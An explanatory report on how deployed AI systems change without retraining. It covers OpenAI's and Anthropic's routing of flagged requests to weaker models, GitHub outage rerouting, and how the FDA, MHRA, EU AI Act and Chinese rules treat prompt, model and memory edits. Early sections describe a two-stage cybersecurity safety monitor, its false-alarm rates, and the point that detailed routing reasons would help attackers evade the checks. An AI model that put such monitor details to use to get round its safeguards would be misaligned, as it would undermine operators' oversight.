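OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and as a precaution treated it as capable of serious cyberattacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks whether a request or an answer concerns cybersecurity, and if so, a slower reasoning model judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI uses the results for, among other things, "routing some high-risk traffic to less capable models".

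The monitor raises many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37.1% of the requests and 24.1% of the answers that the reasoning model flagged were dangerous enough to justify a flag. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more of the dangerous cases. These rates don't apply to everyday use, which has fewer borderline cases but also fewer real attacks.

In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying user described a session on February 12 that suddenly became slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The switch happened again later, even after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a passage, apparently from the company, that describes rerouting notices as a planned feature. OpenAI had apparently started substituting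 models before it had a way to tell the affected users.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, which draws on OpenAI's documentation, that by April Codex displayed a notice and recorded the model's name in its logs. Vaughan also lists complaints of false alarms, including one from February. In an April case, the user was only reorganizing user interface code. OpenAI's staff thanked the user and said the report would help them adjust the classifier.

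After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all requests from an account until the user joined its program for trusted security work or the restriction ended. A programmer whose requests had been wrongly flagged several times might then get the weaker model for an unrelated task. Such routing does not meet the FDA's condition that an algorithm not change with use, even though no model's weights have changed and no text from earlier sessions has entered the context.

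### Routing in late 2026

OpenAI now also uses routing in Dots, its personal agents. According to *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026), a Dot automatically picks a model for each task and can use several in one job. The models include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and OpenAI expects to add more, so the set of models can change without the user selecting anything.

Flagged requests follow different rules depending on the product. The API in the table is the interface through which outside software calls a model.

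| Product | What happens to a flagged request | What the user or developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (April 2026) | GPT-5.2 answers | A notice and the model's name in the logs |
| OpenAI's API | It fails, and the customer may temporarily lose access | An error code |
| Claude apps | A less capable Claude model answers | A notice and a label on the answer |
| Anthropic's API | It gets a refusal, unless the developer has set up a fallback | A code that marks the refusal |

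The Codex row may be out of date. Users wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset...* that by June they could no longer select GPT-5.2 there.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that, for customers with access to its cybersecurity models, the model behind an alias can depend on what OpenAI has approved. Two customers could therefore send the same model name and reach different models.

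According to Anthropic, the Claude apps reroute flagged requests from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 if they concern biology or chemistry, and to Opus 4.8 if they concern hacking techniques. The checks cover everything the model reads, including memories, files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. With Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back, according to another Anthropic help page.

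Until June 2026, Anthropic's safeguard for requests to Fable 5 about developing advanced language models worked without a notice. The company admitted that it "made the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026) and began sending these requests openly to Opus 4.8.

An outside firm such as the hospital's supplier has more control because it calls the model through the API. Anthropic's developer guide shows how to name a fallback model in advance. The supplier can test that model too, or leave the fallback off and have the assistant refer the nurse to a pharmacist.

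### Rerouting during an outage

Operators also reroute requests when a model stops working. On July 20, 2026, an outside provider began returning errors for GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026) records that the company automatically rerouted traffic during the incident, which lasted about two and a half hours. Some requests still failed, and GitHub advised people to choose another model.

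GitHub didn't specify in its updates where the traffic went. If it went to another provider's copy of GPT-5.3-Codex, the weights were the same and only the serving software and hardware may have differed. If it went to another model, users got answers from one they hadn't selected.

An earlier fault with the same model, on March 5, caused errors in about 30% of requests for 18 minutes. GitHub's *Some OpenAI models degraded in Copilot* (2026) doesn't mention rerouting in that case. When a request fails, the programmer at least knows that no other model has answered it.

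### Is routing worth the loss of traceability?

Routing can save a lot, as the worked example shows, and most people don't want to wait minutes for an answer to a simple question. Many also don't know which model suits which question. The rise in the use of reasoning models among free users suggests that the router gave a slower, more capable model to people who would never have selected one, though it doesn't show how many got better answers. Sending a person in distress to a model designed for such conversations also seems sensible, if the router can recognize distress.

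An automatic router makes it unclear which model produced an answer. If a nurse reports a dangerous answer and the hospital repeats the question, the router may send it to a different model, and the error may not appear again. Faulty servers can cause the same confusion, as some of Anthropic's did in August 2025. Evaluators had a related problem with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions in Fable 5's place, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

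Much of this loss comes from hiding the router's choice, and a vendor can avoid that by recording which model answered each request. Even with that record, the hospital has to test each model on the kinds of question it will receive, and test whether the router sorts them correctly. The savings probably justify this extra work for a free chatbot, but a hospital with a few thousand questions a week may be better off paying for the large model every time.

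### What a label on each answer would solve

If every answer were labeled with the exact snapshot that produced it, the hospital could trace a bad answer to a model and compare the models' error rates. It would also notice a moved threshold quickly. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions a week and the large model's share falls from 30% to 10%, the number of answers labeled with that model would fall from about 300 to about 100. Without labels, staff would have to mark answers as right or wrong to detect the change. Even with 1,000 marked answers from each week, a standard test at the 5% level would have only about a 43% chance of detecting the drop in accuracy from 84.5% to 81.5%.

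The label has to come from the software that sends the request. Asking the chatbot, as Turley suggested, has the same weakness as asking Grok about its own prompt, and few users would think to do it.

A label doesn't show why the router chose that model, so a user can't tell whether a safety check raised a false alarm or the vendor was saving money. The vendor could add a reason, but a detailed one would help attackers avoid the safety checks. A snapshot name also leaves out the system prompt, the reasoning effort and the serving software.

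Labeling an answer with the model's name also does not improve the answer. A nurse who sees the name of a smaller model cannot tell from it whether the model is good enough for a question about blood thinners. In an agent, the final answer may depend on dozens of calls to several models, so labeling only the last call could leave the faulty call unidentified. When another program reads the output, a label has no effect unless a developer has written code to check which model answered.

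## When does an edit count as a change to a medical device?

In the United States, an edit to a medical device's software needs a new review if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to what the device is for. Weights aren't part of the test, so one reworded line in a prompt could need a review, while a new logo that requires edits to dozens of program files probably wouldn't. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards.

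### The US test

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) before the manufacturer sells a device with either of these changes:

- a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device"
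- a major change in its intended use

This rule is binding law. A broader rule applies to devices that need the more demanding premarket approval, and it generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

The regulation doesn't define "significantly", so the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) offers a series of questions. This is guidance, which binds neither the agency nor manufacturers:

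1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, it probably needs no new 510(k).
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA cleared? If so, it probably needs none either.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or alter a necessary safeguard against such harm? If so, it probably needs one.
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? If so, it probably needs one.

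If none of the questions points to a new 510(k), the manufacturer records its reasoning and goes ahead with the change. The FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* says the record is required because even a "tweak" is a design change under the agency's quality rules.

Two examples in the 2017 guidance involve a surgical robot that stops if its position sensors disagree by more than a set threshold. In both, the manufacturer changes the threshold to reduce false alarms. In the first, the change lets the tip of the instrument travel beyond the limit that the FDA reviewed before the robot stops, so it needs a new 510(k), even though the manufacturer has judged the longer distance safe. In the second, the software calculates movement more accurately and the tip stays within the reviewed limit, so the threshold change doesn't require a new 510(k).

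A change that improves a device can also require a new 510(k), since a significant effect can be positive or negative. If the manufacturer's risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the change needs a new 510(k) even if it passes every test. If the manufacturer decides not to submit and a test then gives an unexpected result, it should reconsider that decision.

### How a change control plan alters the answer

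In 2022 Congress gave a legal basis to the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA had proposed in 2019. A significant change now needs no new 510(k) if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorized. The threshold for a significant change is the same, but the FDA reviews the change earlier, as part of the plan.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. For the hospital's assistant, the description might be "replace a guideline when its publisher revises it". The methods might include asking it 500 stored questions and requiring every answer on the revised subject to match the new text, with no loss of accuracy on other subjects. The impact assessment would cover risks such as a new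 passage displacing a warning.

Under the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, a predetermined change control plan covers changes that would generally need a new submission without it. These can include changes that software makes automatically to an AI model, so even a continuously learning device could have a plan. But most of the plans the FDA had reviewed were for machine-learning devices, and much of its advice is about retraining, which a prompt edit doesn't involve.

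In a clearance letter, the FDA (2025) warned one manufacturer that any departure from its plan that crossed the ordinary threshold would require a new 510(k). If the manufacturer failed to submit one, the device would be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law.

### UpDoc: a chat interface around a fixed dosing rule

That letter was about UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, which the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025 (K253281). Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by typing, tapping or speaking, and the app tells them how much insulin to take next. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician first sets the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment rule and the blood sugar targets. The software computes each instruction from those settings. UpDoc did no clinical testing for the submission,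 which relied on software, cybersecurity and usability tests and a comparison with an older dose calculator.

The FDA also authorized a PCCP for UpDoc. It covers new default settings, additional insulin products, more dosing features, interface changes and new ways to enter data. Every change must leave the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs give the same dose. The updated software must pass all its automated tests, and blood sugar readings imported from another device must exactly match values entered by hand. The plan keeps the dosing rule locked in the 2019 sense, at least between changes to its settings, while allowing the software around it to change.

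Neither FDA document mentions a language model. In June 2026, however, UpDoc announced that its product was the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes the likely design as conversation on the outside, structured data in the middle and a fixed clinical protocol on the inside. This description is based partly on a patent in which a language model collects information and a separate clinical algorithm sets the dose.

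This seems to contradict a statement from the US health department. After the discussion paper came out in August, a department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisory committee, applies that term only to devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If UpDoc's model only turns speech into data and a fixed rule sets the dose, the FDA may not count the model as integral, which could explain the apparent contradiction. This is an inference, since the spokesperson's reported answer doesn't mention UpDoc.

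The model could still affect the dose. If a patient says "one-fourteen" and the model records 140, the fixed rule will compute a dose from the wrong number. The published plan has no category for replacing the language model or editing its prompts, so those changes presumably have to go through the ordinary test. The plan does allow new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, as interface changes. Adding a language to a menu means translating it, but adding one to a model that processes patients' speech also introduces new ways to misrecognize a number.

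### Five edits to the hospital's assistant

The hospital's assistant may not be a medical device. US law excludes some software that supports a clinician's judgment and lets the clinician check the basis for its advice, so an assistant that cites its guideline might be excluded. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's latest paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices. But suppose the assistant is a device and its supplier has a 510(k) for it.

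The 2017 guidance contains no example with a prompt or a language model, so the answers in the table are inferences from the guidance's questions and its examples of other devices.

| Edit | New 510(k) without a PCCP? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Probably not, unless the edit weakens a safeguard | Question 3 covers safeguards against serious harm |
| New guideline in the index | Probably, if it changes clinical advice and the FDA cleared a fixed collection | Question 4 covers clinical performance |
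| Memory switched on | Probably | Saved notes add a new way for answers to go wrong |
| New tool | Depends on what the tool does | A new function can add a risk or change the intended use |
| New foundation-model version | Probably | It resembles a rewritten core algorithm |

**Reworded prompt.** If the supplier shortens "cite the passage that supports your answer" to "cite the supporting passage", the instruction means the same thing, and the supplier can probably just record the change. Deleting the sentence that refers nurses to a pharmacist when no guideline applies probably needs a new 510(k), because that sentence protects patients from a guessed interval, which could lead to serious bleeding. If someone deletes the sentence by accident, putting it back probably doesn't need a new 510(k), because it only restores the cleared specification.

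A hospital administrator, rather than the supplier, might make the edit. The regulation applies to whoever has the device "in commercial distribution", which doesn't clearly describe a hospital that bought it. The supplier would be wise to decide which lines a hospital can edit and state this in its submission.

**New guideline.** If the FDA cleared the assistant to answer from whatever guidelines the hospital approves, uploading a new one is arguably ordinary use. If it cleared a fixed collection, a revision that lengthens the interval from two days to three changes the clinical advice. UpDoc's plan includes updating dose ranges to follow clinical guidelines, which suggests that such updates can need review. But the plan also includes changes to colors and icons, which hardly need a 510(k), so a change's inclusion in the plan is weak evidence that it needs one.

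**Memory.** In another FDA example, a manufacturer adds a new measurement to its brain-activity monitor. The change needs a new 510(k) because miscalculating the measurement could lead to a misdiagnosis in a way the cleared device doesn't guard against. Memory is similar because a stored preference for short answers could make the assistant leave out the kidney warning.

The notes that the assistant saves afterwards are harder to classify. If the FDA has reviewed the memory feature, saving a note could count as the device working as designed, even though each nurse ends up with a different version. Each note could also count as an automatic modification. The PCCP guidance covers automatic changes to an AI model, but saving a note doesn't change the model, so the guidance doesn't clearly cover it.

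Adding a tool that fetches the same laboratory value from a different database resembles adding the new data channels in UpDoc's plan, so a PCCP with strict matching tests could probably cover it. Adding a tool that calculates kidney function is more like adding the monitor's new measurement. Adding one that can postpone an operation moves the assistant from giving advice to taking action, which may be a major change in intended use. The regulation itself requires a new 510(k) for such a change.

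Two FDA examples suggest different answers for a device that gets a new foundation model. In the first, a patient monitor contains another company's blood-oxygen sensor, and that company updates it. Because the sensor's specifications stay the same, the monitor's maker only has to record the software change that lets the monitor recognize the new version. In the second, a manufacturer completely rewrites a core algorithm. This may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because the rewrite could affect performance indirectly.

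A new model version is closer to the rewritten algorithm than to the sensor. A sensor's maker can test it against a narrow specification, but a new version of a language model can change answers on many subjects at once, as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did.

A supplier may not have time to get this edit cleared before the old model shuts down. The FDA received UpDoc's submission on September 29, 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, while Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. At that pace, a supplier that filed on the day of the notice would still be waiting when the model was retired. A PCCP could prevent this gap, and a Special 510(k), a simpler submission for changes that don't affect the intended use or the basic technology, might shorten it. The regulation also applies when a device is "about to be" significantly changed, which implies that the manufacturer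 knows about the change in advance. A supplier that uses an alias may find out only after the vendor has pointed it to a different model.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's August 18, 2026 discussion paper addresses many of these problems, mostly as questions. It is not even draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether the paper's ideas fit within the agency's existing legal powers. The comment period closed on October 19.

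According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA recognizes that a device can change through its model, prompts, retrieval strategies, user interface, guardrails (limits on what the model can take in or produce) or orchestration logic (which decides which steps run and in what order). The list doesn't include stored memories, which can also change the device's answers.

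The FDA is considering whether to evaluate finished devices as configured. If it does, the test results will apply to a particular combination of model, prompt and documents, and editing the prompt will create an untested combination, even with the same model.

The proposed answer is for the manufacturer to repeat the tests after a change and compare the results with the originals, which the FDA calls re-benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten areas that the tests could cover before a device goes on sale, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's scope, calculating doses, and staying consistent across repeated runs, reworded questions and long conversations. Re-benchmarking would presumably give test results more weight than they have under the 2017 guidance, where passing can't remove the need for a submission. However, an edit that affects only questions outside the benchmark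 will still pass.

The FDA hasn't decided how closely it should supervise each change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorization in advance, with PCCPs as one option for planned changes. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that a foundation model's developer makes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test would be enough.

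Another idea is a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's architecture, training data and known failures in healthcare, along with commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug companies that use it.

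The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. It might not attract many developers, since the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose". Promising to announce an update also wouldn't oblige a developer to keep the old version running.

Responses differ most over whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients are device makers, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch measures only one version of the model, and that paying for the study can bankrupt a company. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. Lenz writes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.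 The proposed monitoring may require new legal powers. Current quality rules also require new checks after a design change, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change.

Lenz also objects that the paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. This is a serious gap, because the pass mark for re-benchmarking has to come from those requirements.

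The FDA plans to use the feedback in future guidance, but Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The agency's 2019 discussion paper led to detailed guidance only several years later. Meanwhile, the FDA authorized its first PCCPs as early as 2020, before Congress had given them a legal basis. The agency may likewise first address prompts and model versions in decisions about individual devices.

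### What the UK workshop discussed

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), presented some of the same edits to delegates at a workshop on February 11, 2026. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* summarizes the delegates' views and is not a statement of policy. UK law doesn't yet formally include PCCPs, though MHRA supports them.

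One of the test cases was a National Health Service (NHS) tool that uses a language model to summarize patients' records. The delegates ranked possible changes to it:

| Change | The delegates' view |
|---|---|
| Refining a prompt or slightly adjusting the workflow | Probably lower risk, and perhaps suitable for a PCCP |
| Giving the model additional trusted documents | Potentially an important improvement, but probably in need of structured evaluation |
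| Switching to another version of the foundation model | Higher risk, and outside a PCCP in most cases |

The view on prompts assumed that the manufacturer would document each edit and keep performance within limits set in advance. These conditions matter more than the label "refinement", since whoever wrote Grok's line about not fearing to offend people may well have considered it a refinement. Delegates also thought that a PCCP shouldn't cover changes the manufacturer can't adequately monitor.

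They wanted plans to specify when a manufacturer would return to an earlier version. That works for a prompt, which the manufacturer can store, but a manufacturer that rents its model can't go back to a version the vendor has retired.

The NHS team behind the tool also tested change control plans using synthetic data. Templeman-Coleman (2026), in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, gives an upgrade from Claude 3.7 to 4.6 as an example of a change a plan might cover, but doesn't say whether a plan should cover it. The team concluded that plans and monitoring work well together, provided there are sound ways to compare performance before and after a change.

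### Many small edits

Suppose the assistant's supplier treats a loss of two percentage points in accuracy as significant. The supplier edits the prompt three times, and accuracy falls by 0.8 points each time, from 94.0% to 93.2%, then 92.4%, then 91.6%. No edit looks significant when compared with the version before it, but the total loss is 2.4 points.

Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, the manufacturer should compare each modified device with the one in its most recent clearance, not with last month's version. The third edit in the example would therefore count as significant. When the manufacturer submits a new 510(k), it should also describe any relevant smaller changes it has made since that clearance.

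If the supplier rents its model, the model's vendor may have retired the version that the FDA cleared. The supplier may then have only that version's saved answers to compare with.

The UK delegates agreed that regulators need to consider cumulative change explicitly, but they were unsure when it should trigger a reassessment. They wanted each plan to track successive updates against specific performance measures and to state when the total change requires a new review. They also pointed out that small adjustments to how a tool presents its answers could add up, gradually leading clinicians to rely less on their own judgment even if the answers stay equally accurate.

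### The EU and China

The EU's MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the group that coordinates national device authorities, applies to older devices that can stay on sale during a transition to newer rules. They lose that right if their design or purpose changes significantly. The guidance generally treats a changed algorithm as significant, but not a bug fix or a security update. A supplier would have to argue about whether a prompt belongs to the algorithm. (Devices certified under the newer rules have their own procedure, in which the manufacturer reports planned substantial changes to the body that certified it.)

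China's 2022 review guideline for AI devices separates changes to the algorithm from retraining on additional data. A changed algorithm generally counts as a major update, which needs the regulator's approval. Retraining counts as major only if the measured performance changes significantly. The US test depends on what a change *could* do, so a retrained model with unchanged scores might still need a new 510(k). A new prompt or guideline fits neither of the Chinese categories well, because it changes the model's answers without new training.

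## When does an edit count as a substantial modification under AI law?

Under the EU's AI Act, an edit to a high-risk AI system is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its assessed purpose. As with the device rules, this test doesn't depend on whether the weights change, so rewriting a prompt can be enough. Whoever makes such an edit may become legally responsible for the system. Unlike the device rules, the Act covers many sectors, from hospitals to hiring.

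### The EU test, step by step

The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it falls within certain categories of regulated products, including many medical devices, or serves a listed purpose such as selecting job applicants. The hospital's assistant would be high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider, usually the firm that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

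Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the change come after the system went on sale or into use?
2. Is it "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment"?
3. Does it affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

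Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer simply keeps using the system.

The answer to the last question is yes if the edit either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If the assistant's assessment relied on the sentence about referrals to prevent guessed intervals, deleting that sentence affects compliance because it removes a safeguard. Adding "you may also advise patients directly" leaves every safeguard in place but changes the purpose, since the provider assessed a tool for nurses. The Act defines the intended purpose partly through the provider's instructions and sales material, so the provider's brochure could help decide whether an edit changes it.

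The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the Commission's general guide to product rules treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Under the guide, manufacturers can also skip tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. A second assessment can therefore be smaller than the first, although it is hard to show which answers a prompt edit doesn't change.

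Article 43(4) contains an exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The article doesn't specify whether a frozen model with a growing memory continues to learn. The bank agent that solved more tasks as its notes accumulated had arguably learned, though its weights stayed the same. An administrator's prompt edit is harder to describe as learning by the system. But the system's provider can still argue that it foresaw the edit in the initial assessment, because the Article 3(23) test of whether a change was foreseen applies to every high-risk system.

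### When a customer becomes the provider

If someone other than the provider makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk, Article 25 makes that person or organization its new provider. A hospital whose administrator deletes the referral sentence could therefore have to carry out the new assessment and take on the provider's other duties. The supplier would stop being the provider of that particular system. The US device regulation doesn't clearly cover a hospital that edits a device it has bought.

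The original provider must still help the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies that this can include handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. It also added fines for breaching these duties. But as CERRE points out, the Act doesn't appear to oblige the new provider to tell the original one about the modification, so a supplier that can't see its customers' prompts may never learn that a hospital has replaced it as the provider.

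Article 25 also applies to a system that wasn't high-risk before. Suppose a company rents a general chatbot, writes a prompt template for ranking applicants, and feeds it job descriptions and CVs. According to CERRE, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, even if the underlying model stays the same.

The result is less clear if the company gives the chatbot to all its staff as a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to compare candidates. Nobody has decided to build a recruiting tool, and no earlier conformity assessment exists to compare this use with. An agent could also take on part of a high-risk task by itself while pursuing a broader goal. CERRE argues that Article 25 isn't well suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behavior.

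### When the rules start to apply

The European Union (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists it as in force. The new dates are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | The high-risk requirements and Article 25 start to apply to systems with listed purposes, such as hiring |
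| August 2, 2028 | They start to apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other systems already in use before the relevant start date come under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". A recital in the original Act treats such changes as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An edit could therefore bring an old recruiting tool under the high-risk rules, which gives its provider a reason to avoid even updates that would improve it.

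The Commission has to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but *Article 96* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets no deadline for them, although it sets one of August 1, 2027, for guidelines on overlaps with product law. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a list of planned documents that includes them. In June 2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming, and they don't seem to have appeared since. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes draft guidelines that came out on May 19, but those cover which systems are high-risk, not which edits are substantial.

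### A recruiting tool with new settings

CERRE's paper works through cases that the future guidelines would need to settle. It is part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in a narrow definition of substantial modification, and the paper warns against a broad one. However, it states that they bear no responsibility for its contents, and CERRE's members also include regulators.

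In one case, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyzes applicants' videos. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification, because the purpose has changed and the new data and feature bring new risks.

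The case becomes harder if the department only adjusts the scoring formula and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings page that the vendor provides. No code or training data changes. Suppose the formula combines a score for experience with a score for a skills test, and applicants need 75 points to make the shortlist:

| Applicant | Experience | Skills test | Total at 60% experience, 40% test | Total at 40% experience, 60% test |
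|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 78.0 | 72.0 |
| B | 60 | 88 | 71.2 | 76.8 |

Swapping the two percentages removes A from the shortlist and adds B. If older applicants tend to have more experience, the swap also favors younger ones, which could affect the system's compliance even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

CERRE doesn't rule on this case, but the answer should depend largely on the vendor's first assessment. If the vendor tested the full range of settings and found that the system complied throughout, it foresaw the change. If it tested only the default settings, the settings page is weak evidence that it assessed what customers might do with it, and the retailer could become the provider by moving a slider.

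In another variant, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. CERRE's answer again depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the update. If it did not, the vendor would have to repeat the assessment itself, because it is already the provider.

Responsibility is less clear if the vendor rents its model and the model's developer points an alias at a new version. The developer may not know that the recruiting tool exists. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A recruiting firm could use this agreement to ask for advance notice of new versions, though a small customer may have little bargaining power.

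### A chain of hospital systems

CERRE's medical case involves four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses A's rating when it suggests doses of anesthetic. System C watches for deterioration on the ward and sets a tighter alarm threshold for patients whom A rated high-risk. System D helps allocate beds, partly using C's output.

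A's provider then recalibrates its model on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had declared this update in a change control plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification of A. But B and C may now receive ratings outside the range their vendors validated them for.

Suppose A labels patients high-risk when their estimated chance of a major complication is above 5%. The update lowers one 80-year-old's estimate from 6% to 4%. The new estimate may well be more accurate, but C now applies the looser threshold to this patient and may raise the alarm later than it would have before. Nobody has edited C, and its vendor may not know that A has changed.

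Article 3(23) applies to a change to "an AI system", so someone who checks each system separately could find no substantial modification even though the chain as a whole has become riskier. CERRE raises this problem but doesn't settle who should be responsible. The hospital is the only party that sees all four systems, so it is probably best placed to test them together. But it may not have the technical information to do so, and each vendor's plan covers only that vendor's product.

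Agents that call each other as tools, such as the hospital's and the pharmacy's assistants, could cause the same problem.

### Which layers can change the risk

CERRE proposes that the guidelines list the layers of a system where a change could affect compliance:

| Layer | CERRE's examples | In the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training, a changed architecture, new types of data | The supplier fine-tunes the model on nurses' questions |
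| System | New tools or data sources, agent software, system prompts that unlock new capabilities | The assistant gains a tool that postpones operations |
| Safeguards | Filters, guardrails, safety thresholds | An administrator loosens the filter on doses |
| Organization | Human oversight, responsibility for monitoring | Pharmacists stop reviewing a sample of answers |

The organizational layer covers changes that would not appear in any record of the software. If pharmacists stop checking the assistant's answers, it produces the same text as before, but more mistakes reach patients.

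The list mentions prompts only if they unlock new capabilities, yet the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts concerned tone and engagement. It also omits stored memories, and "data sources" may not include a revised document in an existing collection. CERRE's more general criteria would cover some of these changes, because they depend on whether a system's behavior has changed enough to significantly affect its performance, bias or robustness.

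A change on the list isn't necessarily substantial, so CERRE also wants examples of changes that do and don't qualify, like those in EU guidance on medical devices. It recommends borrowing a method from draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law, which is to check whether a software update introduces or increases risks that the original assessment didn't anticipate.

Vendors often test an edit by sending the new version to some of their users and comparing the results. CERRE notes that regulators could treat such a test either as development work or as deployment of a modified system. If they treat it as deployment, a provider might need a new assessment before running a trial meant to find out whether the edit is safe.

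### Can a provider plan its way out of reassessment?

Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned, so a broad first assessment could seem to protect almost any later edit. For example, a provider might write that it will "update prompts, settings and models as needed". CERRE calls the breadth of the assessment a strategic choice for providers.

This worry is more serious because outside review is weak. Providers of recruiting tools and most other systems with listed purposes carry out their own conformity assessments, so a recruiting firm could write a vague plan for future changes and then decide for itself that an edit fell within it. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a manufacturer's change control plan before the manufacturer can rely on it.

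But a provider can't assess future changes with a sentence that permits all of them. The exception for learning systems covers only changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance, which suggests that the provider must at least set limits on the results. CERRE likewise argues that changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The high-risk requirements also continue to apply after a planned change, so if a new prompt makes a recruiting tool discriminate, the provider can't defend the tool by showing that it had planned the edit.

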